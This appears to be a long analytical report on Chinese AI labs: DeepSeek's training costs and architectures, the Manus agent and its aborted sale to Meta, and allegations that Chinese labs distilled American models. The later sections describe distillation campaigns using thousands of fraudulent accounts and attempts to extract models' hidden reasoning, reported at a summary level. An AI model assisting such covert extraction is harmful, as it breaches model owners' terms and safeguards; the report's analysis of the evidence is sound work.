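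R1-Zero's answers were unpleasant to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-argument. For R1, the version meant for the public, DeepSeek went back to using examples. It first trained the model on a few thousand solutions that human annotators had helped rewrite in a more natural style, then applied reinforcement learning. Next it trained the model on about 800,000 more examples, most of them the model's own correct answers, and applied reinforcement learning again. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, but o1 did much better on a test of factual knowledge, with 47.0% to R1's 30.1%. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model within a week of its release, in the ranking that corrects for an attractive style.

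### What the $5.6 million paid for

The best-known figure about DeepSeek, $5.576 million for training V3, comes from a table in the V3 report. The main training took 2.664 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and the final adjustments took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total, 2.788 million, by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. It wrote in the same passage that the figure covered only the official training of V3, not the earlier research or trial runs.

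DeepSeek's reported number of GPU-hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checks it with standard formulas that use a model's size and the amount of training text to estimate the computation it needs. These predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure. The paper's cost estimate of $2.9 million is lower than DeepSeek's because it assumes a lower price per GPU-hour.

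A cruder calculation supports the same conclusion. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, so 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens require about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. To finish in 2.664 million chip-hours, each chip would have had to do about 340 trillion operations a second, around a third of an H800's top speed with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek would therefore not have needed a secret stock of chips to train V3 in the time it reported.

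The R1 paper gives a second, much smaller figure of $294,000. It covers 147,000 GPU-hours at the same price: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 41,000 for R1 and 5,000 for preparing data. This is the cost of turning V3's base model into R1, and it excludes the cost of training the base model itself. Together the two figures come to about $5.9 million.

Even the sum omits some of DeepSeek's computing. DeepSeek first tried its methods on a smaller model with a different chip, Nvidia's A100, and the table does not count those hours. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from an early R1-series model, and V3's budget does not include that model's training.

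In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's hardware cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the cost of V3. Both numbers can be right, so the gap does not prove that DeepSeek lied. Servers last for years and are used for every experiment, failed run and customer, whereas V3 occupied 2,048 chips for about two months. Renting only those chips for a full year, at $2 an hour each, would cost $36 million. The $1.6 billion is also an outside estimate that depends on how many chips DeepSeek has, which is disputed.

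The right comparison for the $5.6 million is the cost of a single training run at an American lab, and for the $1.6 billion it is such a lab's total spending on machines. Much of the astonishment in early 2025 came from confusing the two. V3 was cheap to train, but DeepSeek's spending was never limited to that training run. In November 2026 TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* reported that DeepSeek had raised 105.5 billion yuan, or about $15 billion, with the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL as lead investors.

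### V4 and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek followed R1 with a series of updates, ending with V3.2, which DeepSeek (2025) presented as a model built for agents. It released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two versions: V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, 49 billion of them active on each token, and V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights, 13 billion of them active. Both can take in a million tokens at once, the length of several long novels.

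Most of the changes in V4 concern texts of that length. Latent attention shrinks the stored entry for each token but still keeps one entry per token. V4 merges the entries of neighbouring tokens. Some layers merge every four tokens into one entry, which reduces a million tokens to 250,000 entries, and then select the most relevant (1,024 in V4-Pro). Other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry, leaving about 7,800, few enough for the model to use them all. The two kinds of layer alternate, and both also keep the latest 128 tokens in full, because recent words usually matter most. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro has more active weights than V3.2 but needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache.

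DeepSeek also changed V4's residual connections, the paths that carry information around each layer. Researchers at the Chinese company ByteDance had proposed widening this path into several streams that mix with one another from layer to layer. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. To prevent this, it required the matrix that mixes the streams to have no negative entries, and each of its rows and columns to add up to one. Such a matrix can't amplify a signal, and multiplying two of them gives another of the same kind, so the signal stays under control however many layers it passes through.

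The final stage of V4's training was close to textbook distillation, but from DeepSeek's own models. The company used GRPO to train more than ten specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding. A single general model then wrote its own answers and learned to match the probabilities that the specialists gave to each possible next token.

DeepSeek tested one component of V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's. The component, its newest scheme for moving data between experts while the chips compute, made the model run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in general use. The test does not show that DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei's chips, and the version of the code it released was written for Nvidia's. But at least part of the training can be done on Chinese hardware. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of all the V4 models' weights on Huawei's large Ascend SuperPOD system.

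V4's quality is harder to judge than R1's was, because so much of the evidence comes from DeepSeek. The company put V4's reasoning three to six months behind the best models. In a survey of 85 of its own developers and researchers who used V4-Pro for programming, 52% said it was ready to be their main coding model and another 39% leaned towards yes. Employees are not neutral judges of their own company's product, though the respondents did complain of trivial mistakes and overthinking.

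DeepSeek released the finished V4-Pro in August 2026 and V4.1-Flash, which has a new architecture, on 10 September. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) puts V4.1-Flash at 552 billion weights, about a third of V4-Pro's size but nearly twice that of the earlier Flash. DeepSeek said the model beat Kimi K3 on several benchmarks, and Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) reports the company's claim that an October update brought better scores and shorter answers.

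### Borrowing in both directions

DeepSeek built all of this on American research. Its models are Transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and its mixture of experts and GRPO both modify American methods. DeepSeek credits more American work in V4. Muon, the algorithm that adjusts most of V4's weights, came from the American researcher Keller Jordan and colleagues, and Moonshot then adapted it to large models. One of the techniques that kept V4's training stable came from OpenAI, and DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why the technique works.

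R1 also had a precursor in OpenAI's o1. OpenAI showed with a preview in September 2024 that reinforcement learning could produce a model that reasons at length before it answers, but it did not publish its method. DeepSeek released its first reasoning model, R1-Lite, two months later. In January 2025 it published R1's weights and a full recipe for training it, becoming the first to show others how to build such a model.

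American labs also build on Google's Transformer and on one another's papers, so a lineage like this can't separate inventors from imitators. A better test is whether other researchers adopted what DeepSeek added, and they took up GRPO very quickly. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to R1's success. It uses a later variant that discards any question on which a model's answers are all right or all wrong, since the model learns nothing from them. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of the field, also credits V3 with pioneering its method of balancing the load among experts.

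DeepSeek's inventions refute the view that Chinese labs only copy, but they don't refute narrower claims. Most of them make a known kind of model cheaper to train or run, and none created a new kind of AI. DeepSeek's papers also can't settle whether it trained on the outputs of American models, because a lab can do that and still invent methods of its own. DeepSeek may be exceptional among Chinese labs, but the ideas it took from ByteDance and Moonshot suggest that it is not the only inventive one.

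American companies have also trained on DeepSeek's outputs. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security restricted the use of DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, pointed out that the order left unclear what would happen to models that other companies had trained on DeepSeek's outputs, such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

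## Manus, an agent built in China on other companies' models

Unlike DeepSeek, which trains its own models, Manus, the next Chinese AI product to draw worldwide attention, relied on models that other companies had trained. The Beijing start-up Butterfly Effect launched it in the first week of March 2025 as a general agent, meant for almost any job that a user can describe in ordinary language. The Edge Malaysia listed screening résumés, planning trips and analysing shares among its uses, and quoted Yichao Ji, the co-founder and chief scientist, calling it "truly autonomous". At first people could use Manus only by invitation, so most knew it from videos.

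Butterfly Effect already sold a browser extension that let people use several companies' models through one interface, according to Deutscher (2026), in *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*. It built Manus by connecting existing American and Chinese models to tools, a planning method and a form of memory. Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, explains why the company didn't train a model from scratch. He had trained his own models at his previous start-up, and OpenAI's GPT-3 made them irrelevant overnight. Each round of training had also taken weeks, whereas his team could improve the software around someone else's model in hours.

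### How Manus handles a task

Suppose a user wants Manus to rank 20 job applicants by their résumés. Manus sends the model a text, called the context, which contains standing instructions, a description of every available tool, and the request. The model returns one action, such as a command to open the first file. Manus carries out the action on a virtual machine, an isolated simulated computer, and adds the action and its result to the end of the context. The model then reads the whole context again and chooses the next action. This repeats until the task is done. Tasks take about 50 actions on average.

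The context therefore keeps growing, and the model reads about 100 tokens for every one it writes. That would be very expensive without the key-value cache, the store of earlier calculations that DeepSeek worked hard to shrink. If two requests begin with exactly the same text, the computer can reuse the stored results for that part. Ji gives the example of Anthropic's prices for Claude Sonnet, which are $3 per million tokens for new input and $0.30 for cached input. If each of 50 steps added 2,000 tokens, the model would read 2.55 million tokens, of which only 100,000 were new. The input would cost $7.65 without the cache and about $1.04 with it.

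A single changed token makes the cache useless from that point on. Ji therefore advises other developers never to put the exact time at the top of the instructions, and never to edit anything already in the context. Removing a tool halfway through a job causes the same problem, because the tool descriptions come near the beginning. It also confuses the model, because the context still shows earlier uses of a tool that is no longer described. Manus instead leaves all the descriptions in place and, when the model is about to name a tool, blocks the tokens that would begin a forbidden name. The names of all browser tools start with "browser_" and those of all command-line tools with "shell_", so Manus can easily block a whole group.

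Other techniques deal with the model's memory and attention. A long web page can fill the context, so Manus may drop the text and keep only the address, which the model can use to fetch the page again. The model also saves notes in files on the virtual machine and reads them when it needs them. For complicated jobs, it writes a to-do list and rewrites it after finishing each item. The purpose is to repeat the plan at the end of the context, where the model is less likely to overlook it.

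Two of Ji's recommendations go against what a tidy programmer would do. One is to leave failed commands and error messages in the context, because a model is less likely to repeat a mistake that remains there. The other is to vary the wording and format of the record slightly. The engineers did this because Manus, when reviewing 20 résumés, tended to treat each one like the last.

Ji does not report how much each technique helped. He says his team worked by trial and error, completely rebuilding the software four times, and he presents the results as what worked for them. The advice about caching follows from how models and prices work, but the claims about attention and errors are based on the company's experience. Still, four months after the launch, he published detailed advice that any competitor could use.

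### The benchmark and the early trials

The company's main evidence at launch was GAIA, a set of 466 questions that researchers at Meta and the AI platform Hugging Face published in 2023 to test general assistants. Info-Tech Research Group's *Assessing Manus* summarises the test's three levels of difficulty. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and five steps. Level 2 questions need roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools, and Level 3 questions may need any number of steps and tools.

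eWeek's *Is the New Manus AI Agent Better Than OpenAI's?* reports that Manus outscored Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports, on all three levels. On Level 1, Manus scored 86.5% and Deep Research scored 74.3%.

The Manus team measured its GAIA scores itself. *New Chinese AI Agent Manus Is Said to Beat OpenAI's Deep Research* (Liu, 2025) took the claim from the company's website and called GAIA a third-party evaluation, but only the questions came from a third party. A company that tests its own agent can adjust it to the questions or report its best run. American companies also announce scores they measured themselves, so this is a reason to discount the result a little, not to suspect Manus in particular. GAIA also scores the whole system, so to find out how much Manus's own software contributed, someone would have to run the same models on the same questions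 with much simpler software.

Early trials are weak evidence too. BestHub's *First-Hand Look at Manus* praised Manus for extracting the text of a research paper and turning it into slides, but that was one task chosen by one reviewer. Sales are more informative. Asplund's *Manus at $90M/year* estimated that by August 2025 the company was earning at a rate of $90 million a year, with Japan, the Middle East and the United States as its biggest markets. The figure shows that many people outside China found Manus worth paying for, though not that it was better than Deep Research.

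### A new product or a layer on borrowed models

According to 鞭牛士's *Manus创始人肖弘：Manus早于Codex和Claude cowork出现* (2026), chief executive Xiao Hong wrote that his company made Manus before there were any products like OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Cowork, two agents that now do similar work. Asplund's chronology largely supports him. Anthropic had let a model control a computer in October 2024, and OpenAI had released Deep Research in February 2025, but Manus was the first to combine browser control, research and 29 connections to other tools and services in one consumer product.

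The American companies therefore had the main components but had not yet combined them. Deep Research was only about a month old, which had left them little time to do so. Still, Manus was not following an American product that already did the same thing.

Manus can also be described, less flatteringly, as a layer of software on other companies' models. China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026) contrasts it with companies that develop their own. Depending on suppliers is a risk because they can raise their prices, cut off a customer or release a competing agent. Ji saw the dependence as an advantage, because every improvement in the models would also improve Manus.

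Both descriptions are accurate, and the second would count against Manus's originality only if the software layer were trivial. The arithmetic of the cache suggests that it isn't, since good software can cut the cost of the same model's work several times over. When the company replaced this software in Manus 2.0, in autumn 2026, it promised, by its own figures, to use 23.2% fewer tokens on some tasks and to work more than 28% faster. Manus innovated in product design and engineering, but it did not advance the underlying models as DeepSeek did.

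Many American start-ups have worked the same way. Perplexity built its search service, and Cursor its code editor, on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics often call such companies "wrappers", meaning that they add little and that a supplier could easily replace them. This criticism isn't an accusation of theft, and treating it as one when the start-up is Chinese would be unfair. Building on a model is also different from distilling it, because the builder uses the model's answers to do a customer's job and need not train a rival model on them.

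However, the launch coverage did not treat Manus as a copy. SiliconANGLE's *China's new AI agent Manus gets global attention for its autonomous smarts* (2025) compared it to the shock of DeepSeek, and The Edge Malaysia presented it as a little-known start-up that claimed to have overtaken the Americans. Manus is a good counterexample to the stereotype that Chinese engineers only imitate, but its reception does little to show that Western journalists always apply it.

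### The sale to Meta and its reversal

Manus began to leave China soon after it became famous. In April 2025 it raised $75 million from Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, and that summer it moved its headquarters to Singapore. The company had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, and it laid off staff in China as part of the move, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By the end of the year its annual recurring revenue had reached $100 million and was growing by 20% a month, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*.

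Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion. It began adding Manus's technology to its own chatbots and promised to keep Manus running as a separate business. Chinese regulators began examining the sale within weeks. Tech Newsday's *China blocks Meta’s $2B AI acquisition, orders deal unwind* (2026) describes a review by commerce officials into whether the company had followed export and overseas investment rules. Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law".

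In March 2026 the authorities summoned Xiao, Ji and other managers to Beijing and then stopped them from leaving the country, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the foreign acquisition and told the parties to withdraw. *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026) noted that the commission's one-line statement did not name Meta.

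The order cited unspecified laws and regulations, so its motive must partly be inferred. One likely concern was the loss of technology. Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) reports that the deal had already drawn criticism for leaking technology to the United States. Since the models came from elsewhere, China stood to lose mainly the software around them and the people who knew how to build it. If this was the reason, Chinese officials thought the "layer" was worth keeping.

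The Chinese government was probably also concerned about Manus's move to Singapore. China Money Network uses the term "Singapore-washing" for Chinese technology companies that relocate there while keeping operational ties to China. It also cites Wendy Chang of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, who saw the case as a signal that China would not tolerate companies getting around its rules this way. On this explanation, the government wanted to deter other companies from doing the same, and might have blocked the sale even if it had thought little of the technology. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports a chilling effect on Chinese founders.

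Undoing Meta's completed purchase of Manus took months. From the start of June, Meta shut Manus's staff out of its internal data systems (The Business Times, *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, 2026). It also told its own employees to phase out Manus, while the founders tried to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). By August the plan was for Tencent, other early investors and the managers to buy Manus from Meta for at least what Meta had paid. 信報's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* reports that Tencent might take the largest stake, but not a controlling one.

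Manus announced on 11 August that it would become independent again. It also warned that it would delete data some users had created since the day Meta bought the company, to meet the requirements of regulators it did not name. A few days later the Financial Times reported that the government planned to lift the travel ban, and that Xiao had told his employees he would soon return to Singapore. By early September the original founders were running the company on their own, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

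On 8 October it announced that it had raised more than $500 million. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) names Boyu Capital and IDG Capital as the lead investors, with Tencent among the others. The deal reportedly valued Manus at $4 billion, about twice what Meta had paid. Manus had cut its Chinese staff to go abroad, but Xiao said it was now preparing a Chinese version of its newest agent.

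Manus's founders took American investment, moved abroad and sold their company to Meta for a large sum. The Chinese government objected to the technology leaving, and its officials restricted the engineers' movements. These events don't fit the story in which Chinese companies take American technology on behalf of their government, or the one in which American hostility is the main obstacle for Chinese engineers.

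The case still gives American hawks some support, because it shows that the Chinese government can reach a company that has moved its headquarters to another country, at least while the founders are Chinese citizens who can be called back to Beijing. The government has since written some of this power into its border rules. Since 15 September 2026 it has been able to bar citizens from leaving if they break technology-export rules in ways that endanger industrial or technological security, according to Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). But the state's power to compel people doesn't show that they are loyal to it. Anyone who had treated Xiao and Ji as agents of the Chinese state because of their nationality would have misjudged them, since they were trying to sell their company to Meta against the state's wishes.

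## Kimi K3 and the charge that Chinese labs copy American models

Manus used American models to do its customers' work. The more serious charge against Chinese labs is that they train their own models on answers collected from American ones, and owe much of their progress to those answers. American companies and officials have made this charge since January 2025, at first against DeepSeek alone and by September 2026 against six companies. They have given many figures for how much the labs query American models, but have published little that an outsider could check and almost nothing on how much the answers improved any Chinese model.

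### The first charges against DeepSeek

Soon after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had trained the model on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would breach OpenAI's terms of service, according to Fortune (2025). David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, did not describe OpenAI's evidence in detail. He expected American companies to take steps against distillation within months, and said this would slow "some of these copycat models".

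DeepSeek responded in part in its R1 paper, which said that answers from OpenAI's models had entered its training data unintentionally, through ordinary web pages. Any lab that trains on recent web pages will pick up such answers, so their presence doesn't show whether DeepSeek ran a campaign to collect them.

OpenAI took its charge to Congress a year later, in a memo of 12 February 2026 to the House Select Committee on China. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs and of using new, disguised methods to do so, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. In another passage, which Defense One (2026) quotes, OpenAI more cautiously described evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts" at distillation. OpenAI also used the memo to warn lawmakers about China's construction of power plants and to report how fast ChatGPT was growing, so it was lobbying as well as giving evidence.

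Google made a similar complaint around the same time. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*, one campaign sent more than 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini model. Google called this intellectual property theft and blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic gave much more detail on 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and over 3.4 million to Moonshot, but only just over 150,000 to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three.

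According to Anthropic, the labs mainly wanted Claude's skill at coding, using tools and carrying out long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against lists of criteria, so that Claude could serve as the judge in reinforcement learning. And it had Claude write inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks this was probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to avoid censored subjects.

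Anthropic said it had identified each lab with "high confidence" by tracing DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matching Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and comparing the timing of MiniMax's questions with its published plans. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

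These claims are specific enough for the companies to contest, but Anthropic did not publish the records behind them. It could see only what the labs asked and what Claude replied, so it had to infer that they trained on the replies. The inference is reasonable, since an ordinary customer has little use for tens of thousands of variations on the same request. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had responded when it published its article. Their silence is weak evidence of guilt, because lawyers might advise silence whether or not the claims were true.

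In June Anthropic accused Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, of a larger campaign than the other three combined. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, gives the figures as 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer could easily match, so the accusation depends on Anthropic's reasons for treating all these accounts as one customer. SCSP wants to protect the American lead in AI, but it warns that the counts are Anthropic's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them.

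### The White House and Kimi K3

The White House took up the charge on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities "principally based in China" in a memo of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models (PBS, 2026). He named no company. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

Some newspapers went further than Kratsios in their accusations. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) replaced his "foreign entities" with China. The article also said these entities were cracking into American networks to extract the models, although distillation doesn't require a break-in or a copy of the model's weights. But the article did report Kratsios's concession that the copies don't match the full capabilities of the originals.

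Moonshot's Kimi K3 gave officials a specific target for their accusations in July. It is an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, more than four times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot claimed that K3 outperformed every rival except Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Quartz (2026). The company also acknowledged on its website that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", as quoted by CyberScoop. K3 also scored below Fable 5 on an outside measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks. SCSP cites scores of 158 for K3 and 163 for Fable 5.

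Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on 21 July, and Kratsios accused Moonshot by name the next day. Kratsios wrote that distillation plays "a vital role" when developers use it to make smaller and more efficient models, but he objected to covert, large-scale distillation. The White House claimed to have evidence but did not show it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had a commercial interest in supporting the charge, but that same week he called K3 "pretty good" and said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

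The Chinese embassy told Reuters that the claims were "entirely unfounded". The Chinese Ministry of Commerce gave a longer answer on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). A spokesperson said that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and amounted to a double standard. The ministry pointed to Chinese companies' years of basic research and to how soon their models had followed American ones. It added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but did not name any. The ministry did not explicitly deny that Moonshot had trained on Claude's answers.

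The argument from timing, which the Moonshot employee Randy Xian had also made, is reasonable but limited. Fable 5 had been public for only two weeks when K3 came out, so it is unlikely to have contributed much. It could still have contributed something, because the last stages of training can be quick. The 41,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek used for R1, for example, would take 512 chips less than four days, though a model as large as K3 would need more. More importantly, the date of Fable 5's release has no bearing on Anthropic's accusation in February that Moonshot had been querying earlier versions of Claude.

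### The September advisory and OpenAI's charge

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory against six companies, the four that Anthropic had accused plus StepFun and Z.AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the allegations against each company. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had run campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024, and that Moonshot had drawn millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT since mid-2025. They also wrote that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

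The advisory's boldest claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. CyberScoop quotes this line but paraphrases the advisory as calling distillation a critical part of China's industrial policy, which again attributes the companies' conduct to the state. The agencies were more careful, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", and The Next Web rightly points out that a government can be aware of a campaign without directing it.

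The advisory may not be independent confirmation of what the companies had said. Anthropic wrote in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities, so the agencies may have been repeating some of its findings. They may also have secret evidence of their own, which outsiders can't assess.

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. China's commerce ministry replied the next day, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, accused Washington of tying the companies' technical work to the Chinese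 government and military in order to justify sanctions.

OpenAI made its own charge against Moonshot on 30 September. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, it described an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, the notes a model makes before it answers. Customers normally don't see these notes, which would be more useful for training than the answer alone. According to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when the company stopped the campaign.

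OpenAI wrote that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of this activity, but that it did not know whether all of the activity was connected. Johnson noted that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot, and OpenAI told him it would say no more "for security reasons". OpenAI's account is less detailed than Anthropic's from February, which at least explained what kinds of records linked the questions to the labs.

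If Moonshot was responsible for the campaign, most of what it collected could only have gone into models after K3. Moonshot launched K3 on 15 July, more than a week before the campaign peaked. OpenAI traced the first activity to the beginning of July, but at a low level.

Some evidence has come from outside the American AI companies and government. "Stolen Thoughts", a paper by eight researchers at seven institutions, suggested that Moonshot and Z.AI may have drawn on the hidden reasoning of American models, The Stack reported. This finding deserves more weight than another statement from a competitor, but the researchers presented it as a possibility.

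### How much distillation can explain

The exchanges contain little text compared with the amount used to train a large model. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, a figure assumed only for illustration, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 0.3 billion tokens, or about 0.002% of the 14.8 trillion tokens in V3's main training. The table repeats the calculation for the other companies, also using V3 for comparison.

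| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Tokens, at 2,000 per exchange | Share of V3's training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.002% |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 0.05% |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion | 0.2% |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 57.6 billion | 0.4% |

A small amount of very good data late in training can matter far more than these percentages suggest. A model gets its general knowledge from trillions of tokens of ordinary text, then learns how to use that knowledge from far fewer. DeepSeek used less than 4% as much computing for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning as for V3, yet R1-Zero's score on the AIME, a mathematics contest, rose about fivefold.

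DeepSeek measured the effect in the R1 paper, using its own model as the teacher. The researchers trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 32 billion weights, on the roughly 800,000 examples they had prepared for R1, and it scored 72.6% on the AIME. When they instead gave the same base model a long run of the kind of reinforcement learning that had produced R1-Zero, it scored only 47.0%. For a model of this size, learning from a better model's answers worked much better than reinforcement learning.

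Anthropic's count for DeepSeek is about a fifth of those 800,000 examples. Its count for Moonshot is four times the 800,000, and its count for Alibaba is 36 times. So if the labs trained on Claude's answers, they had enough to make a real difference, though how much is harder to say. The small Qwen model had a lot of room to improve by training on R1's answers, whereas K3 is huge and was already close to the best American models, so it may have gained much less.

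The student in DeepSeek's experiment also scored lower than its teacher, R1, which scored 79.8%. The researchers concluded that a lab would still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning to surpass existing models. This agrees with Kratsios's remark that the copies fall short of the originals. Although distillation plausibly explains how a lab stays close behind its rivals, it is a poor explanation for how a lab would overtake them.

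A model's answers don't reveal other parts of its development, such as how Anthropic arranged Claude's layers or kept thousands of chips working together through a long training run. Moonshot had to solve such problems for a model of 2.8 trillion weights. Shen reports that some researchers defended K3 by pointing to its technical innovations. Moonshot had also innovated before K3, for example by adapting the Muon training algorithm.

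A podcast commentator quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) thinks that distillation matters less and less as Chinese labs approach the frontier and rely more on reinforcement learning. He argued that if a model's answers were enough, any lab could catch up with K3 or Z.AI's GLM by training on their answers, and none has. This is a good argument against the simplest kind of distillation, in which a model only learns to imitate another's finished answers. It is weaker against what Anthropic described, because a lab can also use Claude to grade its own model's work or to write tens of thousands of practice problems, and either would help with reinforcement learning.

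By SCSP's reading of a chart of the Epoch index, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 26 points in September 2023 and only 3 in January 2025. Most of this progress came before the alleged distillation campaigns, the earliest of which began in late 2024 by the agencies' account. The gap then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, although the agencies say more companies were distilling. The Chinese labs might have fallen further behind without distillation, so this doesn't prove that it was useless. SCSP acknowledges real gains by Chinese engineers, and says that benchmarks can't separate those gains from the effects of distillation.

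The public evidence therefore suggests that these companies do a large amount of original work and use distillation as a supplement, possibly a very valuable one. DeepSeek, at least, describes its original work in its papers. The evidence does not support the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of how these companies develop AI.

The agencies also objected that the famous $5.6 million cost of V3 leaves out the cost of data from distillation. That is correct, but the data would have been cheap. Even if all 150,000 exchanges had gone into V3, they would have cost $22,500 at a generous $75 per million tokens. The main saving would have come from not having to build a model that could write the answers, and estimating that saving would require knowing how much the answers helped.

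### Theft, broken contracts and the double standard

Kratsios spoke of stealing, and his colleague Jacob Helberg spoke of a heist. The companies, however, describe a customer who gets access dishonestly and uses the answers for a forbidden purpose. OpenAI accused the people behind the July campaign of violating its terms of service, and wrote that they had not broken its encryption, compromised a database or gained direct access to stored conversations. Anthropic also cited its terms and its ban on commercial use of Claude in China.

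China's commerce ministry goes too far when it says the accusations have no legal basis. A company can sue over a broken contract, and opening thousands of accounts under false pretences may be unlawful in itself. But as the experts Shen quoted pointed out, nobody holds copyright in the answers, so "intellectual property theft" is a doubtful description. The hidden reasoning is a harder case, because OpenAI deliberately keeps it from its customers. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

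The ministry's charge of a double standard combines several comparisons, some better than others. Distillation is common practice, as the accusers agree. Anthropic called it "a widely used and legitimate training method". SCSP distinguishes distillation that the teacher model's owner has authorised from distillation that the owner has not.

Differences in developers' terms weaken the complaint that American companies distil Chinese models. Nvidia trained its Nemotron models on DeepSeek's outputs, for instance, but DeepSeek had released R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs. Copying goes in both directions, but American companies have not necessarily done what they accuse others of doing.

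The comparison with books is much more damaging. American labs trained their models on enormous amounts of writing without its authors' permission. Fortune (2026) raised the comparison when Anthropic made its February accusations, and The Decoder found it ironic that AI companies were complaining about data theft. Anthropic can't easily claim that it obtained its material honestly, since it paid $1.5 billion to settle an accusation of piracy. Its complaint about Claude may still be justified, but it rests on the principle that a developer should not train on other people's work against their wishes, which Anthropic's own industry has not followed.

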